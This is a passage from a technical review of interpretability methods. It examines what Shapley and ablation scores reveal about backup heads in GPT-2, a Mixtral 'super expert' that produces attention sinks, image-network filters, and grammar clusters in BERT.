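To check whether any damage to the model would expose the backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, loss of performance and change in output. The score fell to 0.40 on average, so finding the backups depends on which heads are ablated.

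They also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. After ablating the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the eight highest-ranked heads at their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. This is good evidence that the selected heads compensate for the name movers. It does not show what each head computes, and the method works only if researchers already know which primary set of heads to remove.

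### Why the intact model can conceal a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that no score of a certain kind can reliably find backups. These scores use only a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone, all measured in the intact model. The proof constructs a model with a primary component, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. In simplified form, the contribution to the right answer is

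q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 if the primary component is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and b is likewise 1 or 0 for the backup. The irrelevant component n does not appear in the formula.

When q = 1, the total is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n has no effect on the total, and its derivative with respect to each is zero. They also have the same activation in the proof, so a score based on ablation effect, derivative and activation must be the same for both. When q = 0, ablating b reduces the total from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

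Unlike such scores, Shapley values include coalitions without the primary component. This example is the either-suffices game from earlier, so the primary component and the backup score ½ each, while n scores 0. The Shapley value detects a backup that ablating one component at a time would miss, but it doesn't distinguish the backup from the primary component.

### Backups as counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that start to matter after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair comes from components that were already active. On their account, these components constantly oppose an earlier signal. When researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears too, which looks like compensation.

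An ordinary ablation can't easily separate the two accounts, because it compares only two states, signal present and signal removed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They paired prompts that differed only in which of the two names went where, and adjusted the outputs of the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ,

where m is the average of a name mover's outputs on the two prompts, and Δ is its output on the partner prompt minus its output on the original one. At a "dose" of λ = 1 the output is unchanged, at 0 it no longer favours either name, and at −1 it is the output for the partner prompt.

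At each dose, they measured how much a later head contributed to the right answer. If the head switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. The term "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the name movers' signal.

Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, where changes to these name movers can reach them. Seven followed the line between λ = −1 and 1, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, γ = −0.886, so removing the preference for either name, by moving from λ = 1 to 0, raises its contribution by about 0.89. The next steepest slope was −0.127, for L11H2.

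The other negative name mover, L11H10, followed a curve instead. It responds to the name movers largely through L10H7, and the curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7. The remaining two heads, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded, though both are documented backups.

Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues support the importance of L10H7. Ablating the name movers changed its effect by about 1.5, from −1.25 to 0.27. The effects of all eight backup heads changed by a total of only about 1.1, more than half of which comes from L11H2. A search for heads whose effects grow would tend to overlook L10H7, because its effect shrinks in magnitude as well as changing sign.

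The account is persuasive for L10H7 but less so for the heads originally called backups. Their slopes are small, and two of them, L9H7 and L9H0, are in the same layer as the altered name movers and so could not respond to them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that ten heads in one model cannot show how general the pattern is. Their additional test doses lay within the range they used to fit the lines, so the results show a smooth response but do not rule out every other smooth curve.

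On the dose scale, replacing L9H9 with its mean output put 8% of prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to 1, and replacing L9H6 with its mean put 40% outside it. Ablation may remove a head's signal on one prompt and push it well past its opposite on another, but a coalition game records the head as absent in both cases.

### What a full Shapley calculation would add

A Shapley calculation over all 144 heads would sample many of the conditions that single ablations miss, including those without the name movers. But these conditions would rarely resemble the one Gong and colleagues chose, in which only the three name movers are missing before the backup head is tested. A given backup head is added under exactly this condition in about one of every 69 million orderings of the heads.

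Orders that only roughly meet the condition are more common, but they often lack other heads the backup relies on. Suppose a backup works only if all four S-inhibition heads are present and all three name movers are absent. It must then join after the first four and before the other three, which happens in one order out of 280. A researcher who sampled 1,000 orders would expect to see this three or four times, and the contributions from those orders would barely change the average. Real heads have less strict requirements, so this example probably exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a backup can receive a small score even when it is essential after a particular failure.

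No published study appears to give Shapley values for the heads of this circuit. *Circuit Fingerprints* applies the Shapley formula on this task, but to the query, key and value channels within a head, to weight the connections between heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* comes closest. Its results for every combination of ten heads, mentioned earlier, are enough to calculate Shapley values for those heads, but the paper reports each head's smallest, largest and stand-alone contributions instead of the average.

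Those extremes settle part of the ranking, because a head's Shapley value is an average of its contributions and must lie between the smallest and the largest. The largest contribution of the name mover L9H6 is 0.191. The smallest contributions of the S-inhibition heads L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 are 0.366, 0.320 and 0.274, and the smallest for the induction head L5H5 is 0.222. All four therefore have higher Shapley values than L9H6 in the ten-head game. A researcher who assumed that the highest-scoring heads write the answer would choose these four over L9H6, the only one of the five that writes it.

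## The Mixtral expert that mattered for every task

The S-inhibition heads can score higher than a name mover without writing the answer, but they still perform a step of the task by signaling which name to avoid. A component can also matter as an enabling condition, without performing any step specific to the task. For example, a pocket calculator needs its battery to add two numbers, but the battery only supplies power.

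Enabling conditions tend to rank high when researchers average scores over several tasks. Suppose that a model has an enabling component E, a component M that does arithmetic, and a component L that identifies languages. Arithmetic works only if E and M are both intact, and language identification works only if E and L are. Each task is then a both-needed game, with these scores:

| Component | Arithmetic | Language identification | Average |
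|---|---|---|---|
| E | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| M | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| L | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

With nine tasks and a separate specialist for each, E would still average ½ and each specialist only 1/18, so E would rank first even though it performs none of the tasks.

### Scoring 256 experts

Something similar seems to have happened when Dixit and colleagues scored the experts of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers with eight experts each. They used the version trained to follow instructions and reduced each weight to 4 bits to save time. They ablated an expert by leaving out its output, and estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

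The nine subtasks came from three domains:

- Arithmetic: adding and subtracting seven-digit numbers and multiplying four-digit ones, with 30 pairs of numbers for each operation. The score measured how closely the digits of the answer matched the correct ones. It was about 90% for addition and subtraction and 55% for multiplication.
- Language identification: 15 sentences in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model made no mistakes except in Spanish, where it took four sentences for Latin.
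- Factual knowledge: the capitals of 20 or 30 countries (the paper gives both numbers), with Madrid as a worked example. Accuracy was 70%.

Expert 3 of layer 1 stood out in all three domains. Removing it reduced the average accuracy over all tasks by 16% from 87.8%, to about 72% if the drop is absolute or 74% if it is relative. The model could therefore still do most of the tasks without it. Removing the other seven experts in the layer made no significant difference.

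### Redundancy and specialisation

Dixit and colleagues took the small effect of the other seven experts as a sign of redundancy. They looked for more evidence in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

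These results show that the ranking for simple arithmetic carries over to word problems. They are weaker evidence of redundancy, where several experts can do the same job, because an expert may also have little effect if the tasks don't require what it does. In either case, the residual stream carries each token's vector past the layer, so the model keeps that vector even when it loses an expert's output.

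The scores also varied with depth. Early layers mattered for every task, middle layers mattered most for arithmetic, and the first and last layers mattered most for capitals. In layers 0 to 5, experts that scored high on one task tended to score high on all the others. In layers 6 to 31, this was still true of tasks in the same domain, but much less so of tasks in different domains. Dixit and colleagues concluded that the early experts do general-purpose processing and the later ones specialise.

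The different rankings show that arithmetic and language identification depend on different later experts, but it is less certain what those experts specialise in. An expert that matters only for arithmetic might carry out part of an addition, but it might also process digit tokens or help to format a numerical answer. Jiang and colleagues reported no obvious topic pattern in the router's choices, which would be compatible with such specialisation because an expert can receive tokens from every subject and still affect accuracy in only one.

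In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits with a penalty on large weights, a few neurons also became "hubs" that mattered for several digits. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons from such a network reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas a network trained without the penalty still reached 50% after the same removal.

To measure how widely a task is spread over the neurons, Dixit and colleagues squared each neuron's score c(i), divided it by the sum of all the squares to get a share p(i), and computed

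D = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log N,

where N is the number of neurons. D is 1 if all neurons have equal shares and 0 if one neuron has everything. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which they interpret as a difference in complexity. But D is calculated from the scores alone, so, like them, it can't distinguish neurons that cooperate from neurons that overlap.

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not identify which parameters or parts of the architecture produce an expert's contribution. Other research explains much of how expert 3 contributes.

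### A second route to the same expert

A month later, Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, reported a search that used no Shapley values. They recorded each expert's largest output value. In Mixtral, one expert reached 5,600, and the next highest reached 302. They call an expert a "super expert" if its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts, exceeds a tenth of the overall maximum, and occurs in a layer where extreme values first enter the residual stream. They found one in Mixtral, listed as layer 1, expert 3.

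The two papers could still refer to different experts if one's numbering started at zero and the other's at one. Dixit and colleagues state that they count from zero. Su and colleagues appear to do the same, since they number the layers of a 32-layer model from 0 to 31 and list an "Expert 0" in another model. If so, both papers refer to the fourth expert in the second layer.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) had already singled out expert 4 of layer 2. It numbers layers from one, so this is the same expert if it numbers experts from one too.

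The match between the two 2025 papers is an inference, because neither cites the other. It is fairly safe, since two unrelated methods would pick the same one of 256 experts by chance only 0.4% of the time. Su and colleagues found the same super expert in both the basic and the instruction-following versions of Mixtral, so the difference in versions does not undermine the match.

They then removed the expert from the basic version and tested it on nine benchmarks. As controls, they removed one expert chosen at random, either from the whole model or from the same layer, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the average accuracy and three of the individual results, in percent:

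| Benchmark | Full model | Without expert 3 of layer 1 | Without a random expert | Without a random expert from the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.8 | 42.5 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.0 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.1 |

The controls show that losing just any expert, even one this early, would not do similar damage. The damage also extends well beyond the three domains Dixit and colleagues tested. On GSM8K, it is larger than the loss they reported for removing a single high-scoring expert, but the two teams used different versions of the model and different test settings.

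### From one large output to every later layer

Su and colleagues explain the damage by a chain of events that begins in the expert and ends in the attention heads. Combined with earlier work on similar models, the chain has five steps:

1. Mixtral places a special marker at the start of every text. Oh and colleagues found that in this layer, the router assigns the marker almost entirely to one expert.
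2. A few of the expert's neurons respond very strongly to the marker, and its last weight matrix turns this response into an extreme output.
3. The layer adds the output to the residual stream, where it becomes a "massive activation". Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured values of up to 7,100 in Mixtral, compared with a median of 0.3. They occur in only two of the vector's 4,096 entries, and only at the first token, punctuation and a few words such as "and" and "of".
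4. Before each later attention block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. This almost erases the other entries of a vector that contains a massive activation, so such tokens all end up with nearly the same vector.
5. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to these tokens, whatever the text is about. The tokens have become "attention sinks".

The fourth step follows from the formula for rescaling a vector h with d entries,

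norm(h) = √d × h/‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. For Mixtral, √d is 64. If every entry has size 0.3, each becomes 1. If one entry is then raised to 7,000, it becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.003. Whatever those entries recorded about the token has almost disappeared from the input to the attention block.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a common explanation for why sinks are useful. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. The value vectors at sink tokens are usually small, so a head that attends to them adds little to the residual stream. Without a sink, the same head would mix in information from irrelevant tokens, which could disrupt arithmetic, translation and almost anything else the model does.

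### How well the chain holds for Mixtral

The first three steps rest partly on measurements in Mixtral. Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that feed the 50 neurons, out of the expert's 14,336, that are most active on the start marker, and performance fell considerably. The damage is therefore unlikely to come only from losing the expert's usual processing of other tokens.

The evidence for the last two steps comes mainly from other models. Su and colleagues removed all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The massive activations disappeared, and attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. Removing three experts with large outputs in the last layer had almost no effect, so a large output alone does not make an expert important. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an intervention in Llama-3-8B, which has no separate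 experts. The intervention reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049 but hardly changed attention from each token to itself and to the previous token.

Models can also create sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained language models with different forms of rescaling. An extra rescaling step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the proportion of sinks, which was 44.7% instead of 46.0%. The models predicted text about equally well. The link between massive activations and sinks therefore depends on design and training, and not every transformer needs it. This doesn't weaken the explanation for a trained model such as Mixtral, which may have come to rely on massive activations during training and cannot replace them when researchers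 remove the expert.

Su and colleagues also suggest that super experts control when a text ends. Some models repeated themselves endlessly after losing their super experts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the features most closely tied to the weights behind its massive activations responded strongly to the end-of-text marker. This evidence is much weaker, because a badly damaged model may repeat itself for many reasons, and tokens with little meaning of their own, such as this marker, tend to become sinks.

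### Why "arithmetic expert" would have been wrong

Expert 3 mattered for languages and capitals as well as for addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it is not specifically an "arithmetic expert". That name would have seemed natural if Dixit and colleagues had tested only the arithmetic tasks. Testing the other tasks did not reveal what the expert does. Dixit and colleagues suggest that early layers handle general-purpose processing, but this does not quite fit expert 3, because "processing" suggests that the output depends on the text, and the expert's most important output appears to be practically constant.

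The expert's output at the start marker is the same for every prompt. Mixtral processes text from left to right, so the marker can attend only to itself, and its vector in layer 1 is the same whether a multiplication or a French sentence follows. An interchange intervention that copied the expert's output at the marker from one prompt to another would change nothing, so this output cannot encode the digits of a sum or the name of a country.

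This argument does not cover punctuation and words later in the text, where massive activations could vary with the context. Sun and colleagues tested whether such variation matters in LLaMA2-7B, a model without separate experts. Across 100 texts, the largest activation varied by only about 6% around its average. Setting the massive activations to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depended on the activations being large, but not on how they varied with the text.

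The same team also trained small GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the heads a constant to attend to. These models performed as well as ordinary ones and developed no massive activations, so a few fixed parameters can apparently replace those activations.

A Shapley score for expert 3 therefore depends heavily on the type of ablation. Dixit and colleagues removed the expert's output entirely, including the constant. Replacing its output on the start marker with the average for that marker would have changed nothing there, so ablating the expert in an otherwise intact model would not have revealed this part of its effect. Averaging over all tokens would not have preserved the constant, because most tokens do not have a massive activation.

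The original score correctly indicated that performance in every domain depended on the expert when ablation removed its output. That dependence is not evidence that the expert calculates, recognises languages or stores capitals. The expert may also do work that the explanation doesn't cover, since the router sends it ordinary tokens too. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the weights of Mixtral's experts and found that in several layers one expert differed noticeably from the rest, most often the one numbered 3. They suggest that it may have learned something unique, but experts in different layers are separate networks, so a shared number does not imply a shared function.

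### Filters for hair, teeth and eyes

The same method gave more specific results in the face-generating network. Dixit and colleagues scored 1,987 filters pixel by pixel on 32 images, then grouped filters with similar patterns of contributions and removed whole groups.

Removing a group associated with brown hair gave a face blond hair, and removing one associated with blond hair gave a face brown hair. Removing a group associated with teeth closed an open smile, and the face still looked realistic. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth also closed the smile, but a strange dark shape appeared around the eyes.

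These experiments support a more specific claim than the Mixtral scores do. Removing the filters mainly changed the feature identified by the scores, whereas it should have damaged the whole image if the filters were only an enabling condition for drawing faces. This is good evidence that the groups affect hair colour or teeth in particular, although a comparison with random groups of the same size would make it stronger.

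It is still unclear what the filters compute. A "brown hair" group might add dark pigment to hair, or it might suppress a lighter colour that other filters produce by default. The grouping method makes this harder to settle because it used the absolute value of the correlation between two filters' contributions, so a filter that darkens certain pixels could be grouped with one that lightens them. The closed smile may appear because the remaining filters draw closed lips when nothing adds teeth, so it doesn't show that the network detected the missing teeth and adapted.

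The network's last layer is an exception. The roles of its three filters are certain because one is wired to the image's red channel, one to green and one to blue. The Shapley scores are consistent with this, but the wiring alone establishes it.

### Is general support part of the mechanism?

Someone could object that providing an attention sink is also part of how Mixtral does arithmetic. If the later heads need the sink for unused attention, a complete account of how the model adds two numbers has to include the expert that provides it. On this view, the high score did identify part of the mechanism.

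The first half of the objection is right. "This expert writes a large constant at the first token, which later heads use as a sink" is a testable claim about mechanism. An enabling condition has a causal role like any other component, and engineers who want to preserve the model's arithmetic need to keep this expert.

Researchers arrived at that claim by measuring the expert's outputs, following them through the residual stream and observing what happened to attention. The score alone could not have established it, because an expert that converts digits into a form that later layers can add could have had the same score. If "part of the mechanism" means only that the task depends on the component, then the phrase applies to every component with a positive score and gives no information beyond the score.

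Being useful in many tasks does not make a component an enabling condition either. A head that copies names may help with stories, translations and questions about a document, but its output depends on the name it reads. It performs a step in each task, even if other tasks use the same step. Expert 3, by contrast, produces the same output on the start marker every time.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change one ability without affecting the others. Replacing the copying head's output with its output for another name should change which name the model gives. Swapping the expert's output at the start marker in the same way could not make Mixtral add different numbers, and removing the expert to disable arithmetic would also damage the model's French.

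## Published cases of reading functions from scores

Dixit and colleagues avoided mistaking Mixtral's expert 3 for an arithmetic expert by testing several kinds of task. Other studies have assigned more specific roles to high-scoring components, such as detecting crowded scenes or handling a point of grammar.

An experiment can refute such a reading. For example, if a head is said to cause a model's errors but ablating it doesn't reduce them, the reading is wrong. More often, the evidence fits the reading but fits several others equally well. The reading is then unsupported, but it may still be correct.

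### Filters for stripes and crowds

Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by their contribution to its accuracy. Ablating the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters did not change accuracy, so the network depends on the top-scoring filters as a group.

To save time, they removed filters one by one in random order, stopped measuring when accuracy fell below a threshold, and counted every later contribution as zero. The scores therefore describe how much a filter matters only while the network still works.

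Ghorbani and Zou based their descriptions of the filters on images. For the top filter in each of seven layers, they collected the five images that produced its strongest positive or negative responses and generated artificial images that activated it. They concluded that the important filters in early layers capture colour and texture, such as vertical stripes, and those in later layers capture more complex properties, such as how colourful or crowded a scene is.

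The score identified which filters to examine, and the pictures suggested what each filter responds to. Neither shows that a filter contributes to the network's accuracy by detecting crowds. The filter might also respond weakly to thousands of uncrowded images, and those responses might account for most of its effect on accuracy.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found evidence of this problem in another image network, ResNet-50. They set each filter to zero and measured the change in accuracy and error on every image. On average, the 15 images that activated a filter most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. That is nearly nine times their share of the images, but a name based on them still leaves almost all of the effect unexplained. One filter responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and also responded less strongly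 to dog-like animals, which did not appear in its top images.

These results show that a few top images are weak evidence for a filter's overall role. They come from different filters in a different network, so they do not refute the names that Ghorbani and Zou chose.

Ghorbani and Zou had better evidence when they looked for filters specific to one class. They changed the metric to the network's success on that class and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 remaining filters for zebras badly damaged zebra recognition but left overall accuracy intact. One of these filters responds to diagonal stripes. Together, these findings make it plausible that the network uses this filter to recognise a zebra's coat, though altering only the stripes would test this more directly.

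For the dumbbell class, one high-scoring filter responds to dumbbell shapes, but another responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Without the pictures, a reader could have mistaken both filters for dumbbell detectors because of their scores. Ghorbani and Zou recommend using their scores alongside other interpretation tools.

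### Repairs that leave the fault unexplained

Ghorbani and Zou also used their scores to repair a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces. The network had 2,976 filters and was trained on pictures of celebrities. The metric was accuracy on a separate set of faces with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They ablated the filters with the most negative scores, which they called "culprit" filters. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average across the balanced set. It fell slightly on the celebrity pictures.

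This result supports the claim that removing the filters makes the network more accurate on these faces, but it does not establish what the filters computed. Suppose a network labels a face "woman" when its score is above zero. For photographs of Black women in a test set, one filter contributes −2 and the rest of the network contributes +1, so the label is wrong. The filter might respond to dark skin, or to dim lighting if all those photographs happen to be dim. Removing its contribution corrects the same labels in both cases.

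On a brightly lit photograph of a Black woman, the filter that responds to skin would still cause an error, but the one that responds to lighting would not. An engineer who knew which filter the network had could decide whether the next round of training needed more varied faces or more varied lighting.

A component may reduce performance without making a mistake itself. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the name mover L9H6 copies the right name, yet corrupting L9H6 in the clean run improved the metric. Similarly, a filter that correctly detects long hair could reduce accuracy if later layers give its output too much weight.

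Another repair concerned adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The metric was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. However, Ghorbani and Zou point out that the repaired network is still vulnerable to a new attack designed for it. The network's vulnerability therefore did not depend on those 16 filters, even though the original attack did.

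*Fairness Pruning* (2026) ranks a language model's neurons by how strongly they react when the demographic group in a prompt changes, which is not a Shapley score. The attempted repair, setting the most dominant neuron to zero, changed two measures of bias by only 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points and left five of nine generated texts exactly the same. This refutes the claim that the neuron is necessary for the bias. The neuron could still carry information about demographic groups if other neurons carry it too.

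The paper concludes that the high-ranking neurons regulate how the model expresses stereotypes rather than store them. Zeroing these neurons is weak evidence for that distinction, because zeroing a neuron that stores a stereotype could change the output in the same way as zeroing one that amplifies a stereotype stored elsewhere.

### Grammar clusters in BERT and RoBERTa

Linguists group sentences by the rules that make them grammatical, and a language model might use the same groups. Fekete and Bjerva (2025), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, looked for such groups in BERT and RoBERTa, two models with 144 attention heads each. They used 67 constructions from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Three of the phenomena it covers are important here:

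- Filler-gap dependencies connect a word such as "what" to an empty position later in the sentence, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find".
- Negative polarity items, or NPIs, are words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not.
- Binding rules determine which noun a word such as "himself" can refer to.

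The players were the attention heads, and the metric was a classifier's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. To build the classifier, Fekete and Bjerva added a small set of trainable weights to each model. They argue that such weights mostly emphasise information already in the model. Even so, the scores describe the model together with its classifier, not the original model's preference between the sentences.

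Each construction received a list of 144 scores, and an algorithm grouped constructions with similar lists into ten clusters. Six clusters in one model had a close counterpart in the other. These included one cluster made up mostly of NPI constructions, one for binding, and one for filler-gap dependencies. Fekete and Bjerva describe the heads as "responsible for processing" these phenomena, and the clusters as evidence for subnetworks that match linguistic theory.

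They tested the clusters by removing the ten highest-scoring heads for each construction and measuring the loss of accuracy on all the constructions. If the constructions in a cluster share a subnetwork, removing the top heads for one should reduce accuracy on the others more than on constructions outside the cluster. Three of the six clusters in BERT passed this test: NPIs, binding and filler-gap dependencies. Two others had only two constructions each, too few for a reliable result. The sixth, which concerned limits on moving words out of certain phrases, showed no significant difference.

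The three successes are unlikely to be due to chance, since only two of the 125 random clusters that Fekete and Bjerva tested passed. But the test is not independent of the scores. The algorithm grouped constructions with similar scores, so members of a cluster tend to have the same top heads, and removing heads that matter for one member will usually hurt the others. Fekete and Bjerva also mention four data points for a cluster of two constructions, which implies that they included the effect of each construction's top heads on that construction itself. This would make the damage inside a cluster look larger.

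The clusters are also less stable than their names suggest. Fekete and Bjerva ran the algorithm 100 more times and measured agreement with their chosen clusters on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.77 for RoBERTa but only 0.50 for BERT, compared with about 0.28 for random clusters. One BERT cluster contained 25 constructions from nine areas of grammar. The sampling method may contribute to this, because it stops once the sign of a head's score is fairly certain. The sign is enough to find helpful and harmful heads, but the clustering also uses the size of each score.

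### What shared heads show about shared grammar

The ablations show that the classifier relies on some of the same heads for several constructions, but not that those heads apply a shared rule. All seven NPI constructions in BLiMP use the word "ever", so a head that registered "ever" and passed it on could matter for all seven without representing the contexts that allow the word. Many binding examples contain "himself" or "herself", which raises the same problem.

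The same head might also do different things in different sentences. It could detect a negation in one construction and a question in another, and have a high score for both. Conversely, a model could apply one rule with different heads depending on where the relevant words appear. Constructions that share the rule would then fall into separate clusters.

Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge that zeroing a head's output can harm the model in ways that obscure the head's real importance. They also note that BLiMP's sentences are formulaic, but consider this unlikely to affect the scores because the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are equally formulaic. This is a good reply to the worry that formulaic sentences alone explain the accuracy, but it does not rule out that a shared word explains a cluster.

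Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, later used interchange interventions to study two of the same phenomena in Pythia and Gemma 3, models that predict the next word. The sentences in one pair begin "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second needs an object such as "her". They exchanged activations between the two sentences and measured how far the prediction shifted.

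Kumon and Yanaka found that the same few heads had large effects across seven filler-gap constructions. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, these were heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9. The constructions used several different filler words, so the result does not depend on a single word such as "who". A control task about capital cities gave a different pattern. For eight NPI constructions, the important components varied, and they found no single shared mechanism.

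Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences mostly improved or stayed the same, but it also improved noticeably in several other areas, including binding and negative polarity items. Subject-verb agreement improved only in sentences where other words separated the subject from its verb. They suggest that the heads may track the hierarchical structure of sentences in general. If so, the name "filler-gap heads" would be too narrow, even though the heads passed a causal test on filler-gap sentences.

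The filler-gap results make a shared mechanism in BERT somewhat more plausible. The lack of a single NPI mechanism in Pythia and Gemma counts against assuming that such mechanisms are common. It doesn't refute the claim that BERT's NPI cluster reflects a shared mechanism, because BERT processes a sentence in both directions, Pythia and Gemma process it from left to right, and the two studies used different metrics. But that claim remains unsupported until someone runs a similar experiment on BERT.

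### Choosing a different game

Some games support a more specific reading because their players' functions are already known. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, a head's architecture defines what each channel does, so if the value channel receives the whole score, the difference between the original and contrasting prompts affects the result through what the head copies, not through where it attends.

Three other studies computed Shapley scores for whole heads, but from very different games. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) used statistics of the heads' attention. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) and *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) both trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer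 was correct.

| Study | Players | Value of a set of players |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaffra | Attention heads in one layer | How varied their attention is across prompts |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | One measurement of attention spread per head | A classifier's prediction that the answer is correct |
| Katzy and colleagues | One category of attention pattern per head | A classifier's prediction that the answer is correct |

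None of these games involves ablating a head in the language model, so the scores alone do not show that the model's output depends on a head.

### Entropy and compositional reasoning

Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head attended to most strongly on 500 school mathematics problems. The value of a set of heads is the entropy of their combined records, which measures how varied those records are. A head that always attends most strongly to the same positions has an entropy of zero. In TinyLlama, a small language model with 22 layers, most of the highest-scoring heads were in layers 8 to 16. Bouchaffra relates this to observations that middle layers perform "complex compositional reasoning".

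The score cannot support that reading. If later layers did not use a head's output, ablating the head would change nothing, but it could still score high because its attention varied from problem to problem. The same heads might also score high on text that requires no reasoning.

The formula has a further problem. It keeps only the contributions of single heads and pairs:

score(i) = H(i) + ½ Σ I(i, j), summed over the other heads j in the layer,

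where H(i) is the entropy of head i and I(i, j) is the mutual information, or overlap, between two heads. But a pair's dividend is the value of the pair minus the values of its members, which here is −I(i, j). The formula therefore adds half of the overlap when it should subtract it. For two heads with an entropy of 6 each, the results are:

| The two heads | Joint entropy | Shapley value of each | Bouchaffra's score for each |
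|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Always identical | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Redundant heads should score lower, but they score higher. A cluster of high scores could therefore indicate many similar heads.

The overlap that Bouchaffra found between heads in BERT's first layer probably reflects the sample size more than BERT itself. It was about 6.215 for nearly every pair, which Bouchaffra took as a sign of high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. If every head's record were different on every problem, each head would have an entropy of ln 500. Each pair would have the same entropy, so the calculated overlap would also be ln 500, even for unrelated heads.

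Bouchaffra did ablate heads in another model, GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. For cuts below about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. These results are modest evidence that the score helps find expendable heads in GPT-2, but they don't test what the middle layers of TinyLlama do, so the claim about reasoning is unsupported. Bouchaffra also acknowledges that recording only the strongest attention discards the rest of each head's pattern.

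### Explaining the classifier

Ostmeier and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention. Their measure is 1 − Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the head's attention weight on token j. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, and 1 − 1/n if the head divides its attention equally among n tokens. They found that wider attention often accompanied wrong answers, and trained a simple classifier on all the heads' measurements to predict whether an answer was correct.

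They then used SHAP to explain the classifier by scoring its input features. The most informative heads tended to lie between about a third and just over halfway through the models. Ostmeier and colleagues say that the middle layers carry the most "signal", which is accurate if it means information useful to the classifier. But the scores don't show that these heads produce correct answers. A head may spread its attention because the model has already gone wrong in an earlier layer, in which case the head helps predict the error without causing it.

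A score of zero is equally ambiguous. The classifier's training includes a penalty on large weights that favours using few heads. If two heads always give similar measurements, the classifier may use only one of them, so one scores high and the other scores zero although both do the same thing in the language model.

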